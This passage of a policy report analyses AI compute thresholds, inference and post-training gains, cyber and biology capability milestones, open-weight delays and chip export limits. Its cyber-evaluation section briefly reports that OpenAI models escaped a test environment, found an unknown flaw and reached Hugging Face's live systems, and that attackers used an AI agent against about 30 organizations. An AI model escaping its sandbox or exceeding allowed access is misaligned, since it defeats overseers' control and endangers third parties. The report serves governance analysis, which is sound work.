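Whether the acceleration can sustain itself is a separate question. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models AI research with a fixed number of chips and human researchers. For progress to keep accelerating, AI has to take over the remaining human tasks fast enough, and each doubling of cumulative research effort has to more than double the work AI can do per chip. The available data easily meet the first condition at their central values. For the second, Tadepalli divides the growth rate of efficiency by that of research staff:

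0.92/0.86 ≈ 1.07

A ratio above 1 meets the condition. The numerator corresponds to a 2.5-fold gain a year, mainly in the efficiency of running models rather than training them. Both conditions held in 49 percent of simulations, but Tadepalli warns that this figure is not a probability. Uncertainty about efficiency progress alone accounted for 45 percent of the uncertainty in the result.

The model leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments. Ho expects these to be serious, because methods that work in small runs often fail in large ones and researchers have to test them at full scale. He thinks the shortages make a self-sustaining acceleration less likely but don't rule it out.

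A higher g at Anthropic does not immediately lower the requirement for a restricted country. Leading developers publish much less about their methods than they did in 2019, so discoveries now spread mainly through leaks, staff who change employers and other teams finding the same thing independently. Chinese developers can also use AI for research, but with fewer chips they can run fewer copies of it and fewer experiments. An export limit might therefore have to allow for a fast rate of improvement at the frontier and a slower rate among followers that rises whenever they obtain a leader's methods or model weights.

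## Post-training and inference: compute that a training total misses

OpenAI built its o1, o3 and GPT-5 series on one base model, GPT-4o, according to *RL environments and RL for science*, an article in SemiAnalysis, a newsletter on the chip and AI industries. For 18 months, the company's flagship models improved through post-training alone, so an official who tracked only pre-training compute would have seen no change.

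A model's abilities now also depend on how much reinforcement learning it had after pre-training, which tools and software it works with, how long it reasons, and how many copies work on a task. Any of these can let a developer reach a capability milestone with less pre-training.

### Reinforcement learning after the main run

Some developers now use far more compute on reinforcement learning than the 1 percent or so that post-training typically added in 2024. The Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, cites a report that xAI used roughly as much compute on reinforcement learning as on pre-training for its Grok 4 model, about 10^26 FLOP. Counting the reinforcement learning would roughly double the model's total. Ord thinks it improved performance little.

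*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) gives the best evidence on how much this compute improves a model. It reports experiments that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, each one chip running for an hour. Scores rose along an S-curve as compute increased, and the early part of the curve predicted the result of a run of 100,000 GPU-hours. Some changes to the training method changed the ceiling where scores level off, while others only let the model reach it with less compute. Larger models had higher ceilings, so a developer can't replace pre-training entirely with reinforcement learning.

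The ceiling is hard to predict. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) fitted its results with an S-curve, which levels off, and a straight line against the logarithm of compute, which doesn't. Both matched the data well over the observed range.

Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* argues that the returns to reinforcement learning compute are poor. It compares two charts that OpenAI published of o1's scores on a mathematics competition. Giving the model 100 times more inference compute raised its score from about 20 to 80 percent, while 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it from about 33 to 66 percent. At that rate, matching the gain from inference would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes and that the charts contain few data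 points. It also cites an experiment in which a better algorithm more than doubled the slope, so the 10,000-fold figure is a weak basis for a forecast.

### Compute-equivalent gain

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit for improvements made after pre-training. The compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to improve performance by the same amount:

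gain = C′/C

C is the training compute of the improved model, and C′ is what a model without the improvement would need to match its score.

Toolformer, a language model with 6.7 billion parameters, shows how the calculation works. Its developers fine-tuned it to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and other tools. It then beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and dates. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train, 20 times as much as Toolformer:

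gain > (3 × 10^23)/(1.5 × 10^22) = 20

The result is a lower bound because Toolformer did better than GPT-3. The fine-tuning took about 0.1 percent of the pre-training compute, so including it raises the training total from 1.5 × 10^22 to 1.5015 × 10^22 FLOP. A regulator who counted every training operation would still have missed the improvement. On another set of questions, Toolformer beat a model trained with seven times its compute, which demonstrates only a sevenfold gain.

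Davidson and colleagues calculated gains for many other techniques:

| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of pre-training | Cost of running, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
| Agent software that plans and retries | Over 10 on a programming test | None | About 80 times |
| Choosing the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a mathematics test | 0.05% | 200 times |
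| Fine-tuning on a larger model's explanations | About 10 on a range of tests | 2.5% | No change |

They ran no experiments of their own and had little confidence in any single figure. The gains date from 2023 and don't necessarily multiply when a developer combines several techniques. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) reports a gain of about ten for later reasoning models on some science and mathematics tests.

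An improvement with a gain of 20 reduces the training compute needed for a milestone from 10^27 FLOP to 5 × 10^25. But the gain has to apply to the milestone itself, and gains can differ between tasks. One method of training models to follow instructions had a gain of more than 3,900 on that task but none on many other language tests. There may be no measurement of the gain for a narrow ability such as attacking a company network. Davidson and colleagues suggest leaving a safety buffer by starting protective measures before a model reaches the level considered dangerous.

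Officials also have to avoid counting post-training gains twice. The broader estimates of g, the yearly gain from better methods, already include some of these gains, so a projection that uses such an estimate shouldn't divide the compute requirement by the same gains again.

### Exchanging training for inference

Most of the techniques in the table make the model more expensive to run. Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson estimated the exchange rate in 2023, in Epoch AI's *Trading off compute in training and inference*:

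| Kind of task | Extra inference compute | Reduction in training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks | 10 to 100 times | About 10 times |
| Tasks that need several steps of reasoning or split into easier parts | 100 to 1,000 times | About 100 times |
| Tasks where a computer can cheaply check many attempts | 100,000 to 1,000,000 times | 1,000 to 10,000 times |

They had seen the last rate only in programming and formal mathematical proofs. It comes from running a model many times and keeping an answer that works. If a model solves a problem in 1 percent of independent attempts, 100 attempts give it a 63 percent chance of at least one success, and 500 give it more than 99 percent.

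Trying many answers works only if they are easy to check and failures do little harm. Both conditions hold for an attacker who tests ways of breaking into a program on a private copy, but not for an intruder in a live network, where each failed attempt may alert the defenders. Someone trying to produce a pathogen can't easily check thousands of answers.

For a single task, even a very large increase in inference takes little compute compared with training. Producing one token takes roughly the square root of a model's training compute, or about 10^12 FLOP for a model trained with 10^24. An answer of 1,000 tokens takes 10^15 FLOP, and a million attempts at the task take 10^21, a thousandth of the training compute. One A100 chip at 40 percent utilization could run all of them in about three months.

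In experiments with the board game Hex, Villalobos and Atkinson found that the tradeoff between training and inference compute disappeared as programs approached perfect play. They also expected little benefit from combining more than two techniques for making this tradeoff, since many work in similar ways.

Ruiloba Portilla tested the trade-off between training and inference compute on more recent models. To score 70 percent on a test of difficult science questions, the best models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300 output tokens. The best trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million, or about 14 times as many. His summary gives a factor of 25 (1.4 orders of magnitude), which doesn't match these counts. The difference in inference compute may be smaller than the difference in tokens, because smaller models use less compute per token. If the models trained with less compute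 had about a third as many parameters, as the Chinchilla law implies, they used only four or five times as much inference compute.

He also found that more heavily trained models scored higher at every token budget, and that in every period he studied, scores stopped rising beyond some budget, which generally grew over time. In a comparison of two OpenAI models released on the same day, the one with nine times the training compute usually gained more from extra reasoning on harder tests. Two models are a small sample, but the result suggests that a lightly trained model can't gain the most difficult abilities just by reasoning longer.

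His data came mostly from science and mathematics tests, and he used estimates of training compute for most closed models. The data also don't cover repeated attempts, the technique with the largest savings in the 2023 estimates. His results are therefore better evidence about longer reasoning than about inference as a whole.

### Ord's argument against training thresholds

Ord argues that extra inference compute can make a model trained below a legal threshold as capable as one trained above it. In his example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP uses 10,000 times more inference compute and performs like one trained with 10^27. This would matter most to someone who needs high performance on only a few tasks, such as finding the information needed to obtain a biological weapon, because they could use a huge amount of compute on each task.

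*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), an earlier version of Ord's paper, warned that inference scaling "threatens to break this entire approach". By October 2025, Ord no longer thought thresholds necessarily had to be abandoned, noting that heavily trained models also benefit from inference and that current techniques often reach a plateau.

The 10,000-fold example is optimistic about what inference can do. By the 2023 estimates, a thousandfold reduction in training compute takes at least 100,000 times more inference and is possible only where answers are easy to check. Ruiloba Portilla's token counts imply that the same reduction would take only about 3,000 times more inference if the 14-fold exchange could be repeated three times, but the plateaus he reports make that doubtful. For most tasks, the evidence supports a 10- to 100-fold reduction, which is still enough to reach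 a milestone under a training limit set just below its requirement.

Inference can also improve the next model. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero searched through possible moves to play better than its neural network could alone. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the moves the search had chosen, and repeated the process. After three days of training, the program won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. When Ord wrote, he knew of no laboratory that had made the full cycle work for language models. Ruiloba Portilla couldn't observe it in his data either, but he points out that falling inference costs make it easier to try.

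### Why a limit on chips still matters

Extra inference also needs chips. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* explains that running twice as many copies of a model takes twice the inference compute. Ord calculates that using 100 times more inference per task cuts the number of copies a developer can run to 1 percent. Suppose a country's chips could run 50,000 copies of an automated AI researcher. If the country can reach the same ability only by using 100 times more inference, it can run 500. Limiting its chips would then slow its research, even if limits on the size of its training runs had failed to stop it from reaching that ability.

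Inference already accounts for much of AI computing. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) cites a ratio of about four to one between inference and training compute. Epoch AI notes that companies with little compute find it harder not only to train bigger models but also to run experiments and serve many users.

The reply is much weaker for abilities that need few copies of a model. Advising one novice or attacking one network may take a tiny share of a country's chips, even with long reasoning and repeated attempts. Ord also expects chip export controls to become less effective, because inference doesn't need one huge data center and more companies can provide it. His point is mainly about enforcement, since inference still requires chips, including ones suited to it such as Nvidia's H20.

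A fixed stock of chips also supports more work each year. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while compute capacity grew 2.6-fold. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to score about 27 percent on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. That December, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached about the same score with about 5 million. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given ability falls roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. Part of this decline comes from better hardware, which export controls may keep from a restricted country, but smaller models and shorter reasoning let the country do more with whatever chips it has.

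### Which operations to count

*Beyond Training* (2026) compared existing compute thresholds and found none that imposes a duty tied to inference. Even for training, lawmakers have to decide which operations to count. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and so poses "systemic risk", if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to calculate that total.

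The European Commission generally asks developers to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. For example, a developer that generates 100 private training samples and keeps 10 has to count the compute used to generate all 100. But it can leave out compute used for failed experiments, safety tests and training a teacher model for distillation.

Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, recommend counting all the resources a developer uses to produce the final system, because developers will exploit any exception. They note that the widely quoted $6 million budget for DeepSeek-V3 leaves out the training of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model that DeepSeek partly distilled into V3. They would exempt work that only reduces risk, and would also exempt openly available models and data unless the developer itself had recently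 released them. They read an earlier draft of the Commission's guidelines as counting teacher models, but the final version excludes them.

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, would adjust for the techniques a developer uses:

| Compute | European Commission | Casper and colleagues | Pistillo and Villalobos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-training | Count | Count, unless it only reduces risk | Count if above 15% of the original training |
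| Private synthetic data | Count, including discarded samples | Count | No specific rule |
| Discarded runs | Leave out failed experiments | Count | No specific rule |
| Teacher's training | Leave out | Count, unless the teacher is an open resource | Regulate the student if the teacher is above the threshold, or lower the student's threshold about tenfold |
| Inference after release | Leave out | No specific rule | Convert the excess into training compute and add it |

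Suppose a hypothetical model has a main training run of 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Its developer uses another 10^24 on reinforcement learning, 10^24 on private synthetic data and 2 × 10^24 on failed experiments. The developer also distills the model from a private teacher trained with 10^26 FLOP. Under the Commission's guidelines, the total is 6 × 10^24, below the EU threshold. Under Casper and colleagues' principles, it is about 1.1 × 10^26, roughly 18 times as much. Pistillo and Villalobos would regulate the model because of its teacher. In this example, the choice of what to count changes the total far more than the 30 percent error the Commission allows in estimates.

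Casper and colleagues' approach closes the most loopholes, but deciding which basic research contributed to a model would be difficult. They would require itemized reports to make those decisions visible. Pistillo and Villalobos's 15 percent rule is easier to apply, but its justification is weak for narrow dangers. They derived it from the Chinchilla law, under which about 14 percent more pre-training compute detectably improves average text prediction. The rule would not have counted Toolformer's fine-tuning, which used 0.1 percent as much compute as pre-training.

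One proposed rule for inference would treat a model trained with 10^24 FLOP as a 10^26 FLOP model if it spends about 1,000 times the usual compute on a request. To apply the rule, a regulator would need to know how customers run the model, and the right conversion from inference compute to training compute differs from task to task. Ord suggests setting a lower threshold for models trained to use a lot of inference, or testing the model's abilities with a large amount of inference compute. MIRI's proposed treaty has a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for post-training.

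All of these rules assume that the developer hands over its records. A government setting an export limit usually can't inspect a foreign developer's records, but it still has to decide which operations to count in its estimate. If it leaves out failed experiments that a rival would also have to run, or private teacher models that the rival would have to train for itself, the estimate will understate how many chips the rival needs. If it includes the training of a teacher model that the rival can download for free, the estimate will be too high.

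Reinforcement learning also takes more chip time per operation. Epoch AI's *R and D vs training compute* assumes that chips reach 15 to 35 percent of their top speed in pre-training and 5 to 20 percent in reinforcement learning. At the midpoints of those ranges, reinforcement learning needs twice as many chips as pre-training to perform the same number of FLOP in the same time.

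## Checking the projections against dangerous capabilities that have arrived

By December 2026, AI models had reached or approached all three example milestones: helping a novice make a biological weapon, attacking a company network unaided, and automating AI research. To compare the projections with events, an analyst needs the date a model first reached each milestone and the compute used to train it. The same two facts about the first open-weight or cheaper model to match it would show how fast the compute requirement fell. Public tests provide most of the dates for cyberattacks but few for the other milestones, and leading developers rarely publish training compute.

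### Biology

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than it had used on any earlier model, because it could no longer rule out that the model would seriously help someone make a weapon. In one Anthropic trial, participants who used Opus 4 to write plans for acquiring a biological weapon scored about 2.5 times as high as those who had only the internet. That July, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT Agent as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, also as a precaution. Neither company had firm evidence that a novice could succeed with its model's help.

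The dates therefore mark when the companies could no longer rule out the danger, which may be before it arose. Writing a plan is also very different from carrying it out in a laboratory. Between June and August 2025, the research group Active Site gave 153 novices a series of laboratory tasks that together resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence. Of those who could use AI models, 5.2 percent completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of those who had only the internet. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but chance could explain the differences.

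Only about nine people finished in total, so the trial could have detected only a very large effect. It also tested the models of mid-2025, which are now far behind the frontier. The result suggests that the companies acted before their models made much practical difference to novices, but it doesn't show when models began to make that difference.

There is even less evidence on open-weight models. In August 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to be as capable as possible in biology, and judged that it fell short of "High". This result covers only one model from one developer, so it can't show when the first open-weight model reached that level.

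### Attacks on company networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, tests models on simulated networks called cyber ranges. One of them, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines, and an attacker needs 32 steps to get from first access to control of the whole network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete them.

On March 30, 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported that the best public models could complete more than half of a simulated attack on a company, but that none could finish it. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) says the best models had made almost no progress eighteen months earlier. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview eight days after the NCSC's report. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* found that the model finished The Last Ones,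 a simulated attack on a corporate network, in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of AISI's ranges, as Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports. A newer version of Mythos Preview then completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. It also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that the first version had failed to complete. Anthropic had substantially improved the model's results without releasing a new model, so even a precise compute figure for "Mythos Preview" might describe only one of its versions.

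The Last Ones is an easy target in some respects. AISI planted a route through the network, nobody defends the network, and attackers aren't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, simulates a company that does sensitive research. It has no planted route, and security specialists helped design and review it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) reported that both OpenAI models had succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had always failed.

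The models had to recover the scrambled password of an administrator in the research part of the network. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the models formed hypotheses about the network's defences, tested them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do on earlier ranges. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

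AISI attached several caveats. A misconfigured router let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. The network had automatic protection on each machine, but no people or AI systems responded to the attack, and AISI had turned off an important Windows defence for technical reasons. The network also had no cloud services, which is unusual for a company today. But a larger budget, better software around the model or a human guide could all have made the attacks more effective.

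A milestone's date also depends on which models someone has tested. OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra on September 3, according to the Indian news outlet Mathrubhumi, so the ability existed about three months before AISI published its result. AISI had not yet tested other companies' models on Zero Energy, so one of them might have succeeded earlier.

Real attacks make the dates even less certain. In September 2025, seven months before any model completed The Last Ones, Anthropic detected a campaign in which state-sponsored attackers had an AI agent do an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work against about 30 organizations. Woodward and Rogoyski report that humans stepped in at only a few decision points, but had to check the results because the agent sometimes invented them. In July 2026, five months before AISI reported the Zero Energy result, OpenAI models escaped a test environment,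 found an unknown software flaw and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

The wording of the milestone matters here too. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved the Zero Energy network, although OpenAI had rated the model "High", the level for attacks on "reasonably hardened targets". Either the network is harder than "reasonably hardened" or OpenAI was being cautious.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* measures the same jump in ability using tests in which models try to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded at 14 percent of the easy challenges, 15 percent of the medium ones and 17 percent of the hard ones. GPT-6 Astra succeeded at 63, 30 and 39 percent. Neither solved any of the "elite" challenges. Both did at least as well on the hard challenges as on the medium ones, so the difficulty labels were a poor guide to what the next model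 could do.

### How soon open-weight models followed

The delay between closed and open-weight models matters because anyone who has a model's weights can remove its safeguards. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two Chinese open-weight models with earlier closed models on the cyber ranges and on 70 shorter tasks, each testing a specific skill such as finding a flaw in a program.

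AISI concluded that the open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reports that DeepSeek put its V4 model three to six months behind the leaders. AISI cautioned that open-weight models might not match the recent jump by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 as quickly.

Kimi K3, released by the Chinese company Moonshot AI on July 16, 2026, provided an early test. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), assessed it within a week. According to CAISI (2026), it completed The Last Ones once in 10 attempts and reached step 17 on average, while the most capable US models reached step 28.5. TechInformed reports that Moonshot later released the weights.

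Kimi K3 did worse at writing exploits, the programs that use a software flaw to break into a system. ExploitBench tests models on 41 flaws in the software that runs web-page code in Google's Chrome browser, with partial credit for each stage of an attack. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent, ahead of 24 percent for GLM-5.2, previously the most capable open-weight model in this field. The leading US models averaged 76.2 percent, according to ThreatCluster's *Scmp Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed*. Kimi K3 never reached the final stage, in which the attacker runs code of their choice on the target, while the most capable models reached it for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

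The measured delay therefore depends on the test:

| Open-weight model | Measure | Closed model it matched | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70 short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | 70 short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Average steps in The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5 | Nearly 7 months |
| Kimi K3 | Average steps in The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 5 months |
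| Kimi K3 | Completing The Last Ones at least once | Claude Mythos Preview | Just over 3 months |
| Kimi K3 | Running chosen code in ExploitBench | None of the leaders | Unknown |

The delay of just over three months is the least reliable figure, because a first success depends partly on luck. A model with a true success rate of 10 percent would fail all 10 attempts about 35 percent of the time. Opus 4.6, which came out in February and never completed the range, may have been about as capable as Kimi K3, since it averaged 16 steps and Kimi K3 averaged 17.

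The assessment of Kimi K3 was also preliminary. The way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests the evaluators could run, so Kimi K3's overall cyber rating is based on ExploitBench alone. The evaluators disabled the American models' safeguards, so the gap reflects the models' full ability rather than what ordinary users can get from them. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

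Open-weight models are also cheaper to use. AISI calculated that an attempt of 100 million tokens on a range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. However, the DeepSeek model didn't get as far in The Last Ones as Claude Sonnet 4.5, a weaker closed model from seven months earlier.

### AI research

OpenAI's researchers delegate much of their work to AI agents, and the company estimates how often the agents finish a task without anyone stepping in. It published the results in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives these success rates:

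| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Fitting S-curves to these figures suggests that the length of tasks agents complete at a given success rate grew about fourfold in seven months, doubling every three and a half months. METR's time horizon has recently grown at a similar rate, about tenfold a year. But researchers also changed which tasks they delegated, so some of the improvement may come from choosing tasks better.

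The agents succeed much less often than the test results would suggest. In October they still failed at more than half the tasks that take a person two to four hours, even though METR had estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had an even chance on 12-hour tasks as early as February. The comparison is imperfect because different companies made the models and METR's tasks are tidier than everyday research. Even so, a forecaster who relied on METR's horizons would probably have got the pace of improvement about right but expected useful automation too early.

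OpenAI's agents have approached the milestone of an entry-level researcher, but these figures don't show that they have reached it. Researchers OpenAI interviewed criticized the agents' judgment. They also credited people with the sample of ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that OpenAI examined, although Codex helped produce key insights for the pre-training of GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic instead measures the share of its AI research and development work that Claude leads, which rose from less than 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August. Claude "leads" a task when it does most of the work from a broad instruction under human supervision, and some of the ratings come from Claude itself.

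### The training compute behind the results

The table combines the dates with what is known about training compute.

| Milestone | First model known to reach or approach it | Evidence | Its training compute | First known open-weight match | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious help to a novice in biology | Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Anthropic could not rule it out | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
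| Short cyber tasks at the level of Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | AISI's 70 tasks | Unknown | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, April 2026; 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP in pre-training, within a factor of 3 | 5 months |
| Unaided attack on a weakly defended network | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | AISI: 3 of 10 attempts at The Last Ones | Unknown | Kimi K3, July 2026; perhaps 2 × 10^25 FLOP, within a factor of 31 | Just over 3 months |
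| Unaided attack on a hardened network | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | AISI: every completed run on Zero Energy | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Automated AI research | OpenAI's agents, October 2026 (approached) | OpenAI: 46% of tasks of 2 to 4 hours | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Only the figure for DeepSeek-V4-Pro comes from details that the developer published. The one for Kimi K3 is a guess. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, but the calculation requires the number active for each token and the amount of training data. If Moonshot used the same active share and the same number of tokens as DeepSeek, pre-training took:

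6 × (86 × 10^9) × (33 × 10^12) ≈ 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP

Epoch AI's widest error band, a factor of 31 either way, is appropriate for a guess like this. It gives a range from about 5 × 10^23 to 5 × 10^26.

A similar guess for Mythos Preview could start from Grok-3, which passed 10^26 FLOP in February 2025. Growth of 4.4-fold a year would bring the largest runs to about 6 × 10^26 by April 2026. With the same error band, the range is about 2 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^28. This overlaps the range for Kimi K3, so either model could have taken more compute, even though the central estimates are more than 30 times apart. The trend may also give the wrong estimate for Mythos Preview, as it would have for GPT-5, which OpenAI built on the much older GPT-4o.

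Even an exact figure for Mythos Preview's compute would be only an upper limit on the compute needed to complete The Last Ones in April 2026, because Anthropic had no reason to look for the smallest model that could do it. Kimi K3's compute is also an upper limit for July, and only for the weaker standard of one success in 10.

A model's failure at a task doesn't establish the missing lower limit on training compute. GPT-5.6 Sol failed at Zero Energy, but a developer with better methods might have succeeded with the same training compute. AISI also found that Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, so a model that fails with one inference budget may succeed with a larger one.

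The most useful data point is DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which by April 2026 matched Claude Opus 4.5 on short cyber tasks with about 10^25 FLOP of pre-training and an unknown amount of post-training. A rule that applied only above 10^26 FLOP would have missed the model unless post-training had raised its total compute tenfold. If DeepSeek trained on other companies' models, a developer without access to them might need more compute.

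The same comparison can't measure how fast the compute requirement falls. If Opus 4.5 took as much compute as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the comparison gives no evidence of a fall. If it took three times as much, the apparent fall over five months, compounded, equals a 14-fold fall per year, and if it took 30 times as much, about 3,500-fold. All three ratios are possible, but none would accurately measure how much methods improved, because neither developer was trying to minimize compute.

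### What earlier projections implied

Missing compute figures matter less for the theoretical estimates, because some of them were too high for any developer to have reached. If an expert's attack on The Last Ones takes up 100,000 tokens and a human judge is 50 times slower than an ideal one, the Direct Approach estimates that training requires about 10^37 FLOP. A hundred million A100 chips running at full speed for a year would perform about 10^30 FLOP. Mythos Preview completed the attack with less training compute than that, so the estimate was at least ten million times too high.

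The result does not contradict Barnett and Besiroglu, who offered only an upper bound, or Cotra, whose estimates concern a much broader ability. But an official who had used either set of figures to set a limit for cyberattacks would have set it far too high. Even the lowest of Cotra's anchors, with a median of 10^27 FLOP, is about 100 times the pre-training compute of DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

Extrapolation from test results came much closer, though it also underestimated progress. In November 2025 AISI estimated that AI cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and by February it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then "substantially exceeded" the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. It was unclear whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

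Over a year, a doubling time of eight months gives a 2.8-fold increase and one of 4.7 months gives a 5.9-fold increase, which is about twice as large. If these doublings refer to the length of task a model can complete, the difference can be converted into compute. Ho and colleagues' results imply that, with methods unchanged, a model would need about 3.4 times the compute to complete tasks twice as long. This relationship comes mainly from software tasks and may not hold for hacking, but it suggests that a revision AISI made within three months would change an export limit by a factor of about three.

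A better test would directly measure the least compute needed to train a model that can complete The Last Ones. A developer would train models of several sizes with its current methods and find the smallest that still succeeds. Leading developers often train smaller models before a large run, so they may already have much of the data. Publishing the result would help officials set a limit, but rivals would also learn how little compute they need.

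## From training compute to chips: what US export limits measure

Exporters sell chips, so officials have to turn a compute requirement into a number of chips before they can write it into a rule. The number is the total operations divided by what one chip performs during the run:

chips = C / (peak speed × utilization × seconds)

C is training compute in FLOP and peak speed is in FLOP/s. Nvidia's H100 has a peak speed of about 989 trillion FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers. For a run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days at 40 percent utilization:

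10^26 / (9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 7,776,000) ≈ 32,500 H100s

DeepSeek published enough about its V3 model to check the formula. V3 has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Pre-training took about 54 days on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. At 40 percent utilization, the formula gives about 1,770 chips, 13 percent fewer than DeepSeek used. That error is much smaller than the uncertainty in a compute requirement.

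The assumptions about how the developer trains matter more. For the same 10^26 FLOP:

| Assumptions | H100s needed |
|---|---|
| 90 days, 16-bit numbers, 40% utilization | 32,500 |
| The same, but 30% utilization | 43,300 |
| The same, but 30 days | 97,500 |
| The same, but 180 days | 16,200 |
| The same, but 8-bit numbers | 16,200 |
| 365 days and 8-bit numbers | 4,000 |

### Longer runs, shorter numbers and linked sites

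A developer with few chips can train for longer, but only up to a point, because methods improve during the run and a rival that starts later needs less compute. If the compute required falls g-fold a year and the number of chips is fixed, a run that would take longer than 1/ln(g) years finishes sooner if the developer waits for better methods before starting. That limit is about 160 days if g is 10 and about 330 days if g is 3. If a rival is willing to train for that long, an official who assumes a 90-day run may overestimate the chips it needs by a factor of about two to four.

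Using shorter numbers also saves chips. An H100 performs about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. The 8-bit numbers produce larger rounding errors, so developers keep the most sensitive calculations at higher precision and rarely get the full doubling. DeepSeek used 8-bit numbers for much of V3's training.

The formula also assumes the chips work as one cluster. Chips in separate data centers can share a training run, but they have to exchange updates to the model's parameters. For a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, like DeepSeek-V4-Pro, one exchange of 16-bit updates involves sending about 3.2 trillion bytes. That takes more than four minutes over a link carrying 100 billion bits per second. If a training step takes 20 seconds, exchanging updates after every step would leave the chips idle most of the time. Exchanging them every 500 steps would add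 less than 3 percent to the training time.

Google DeepMind published a method of this kind, called DiLoCo, in 2023. In tests on small models, training across eight groups of chips worked about as well as standard training, even though the groups communicated 500 times less often. Google had already trained its largest Gemini model across several data centers, using fast links between them. A limit on the chips in one building therefore doesn't reliably limit the size of a training run.

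### Total processing performance and performance density

US rules rate a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it operates on. If a chip supports several number formats, the highest result counts. The H100 scores about 15,800 with either 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, because it processes 8-bit numbers twice as fast.

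An official can convert TPP back into a training run:

C = (TPP × 10^12 / bit length) × utilization × seconds

A training run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, with 16-bit numbers and 40 percent utilization, needs chips totaling about 514 million TPP. A developer who switches to 8-bit numbers needs half as much. A limit in TPP therefore allows more FLOP as developers learn to train with shorter numbers.

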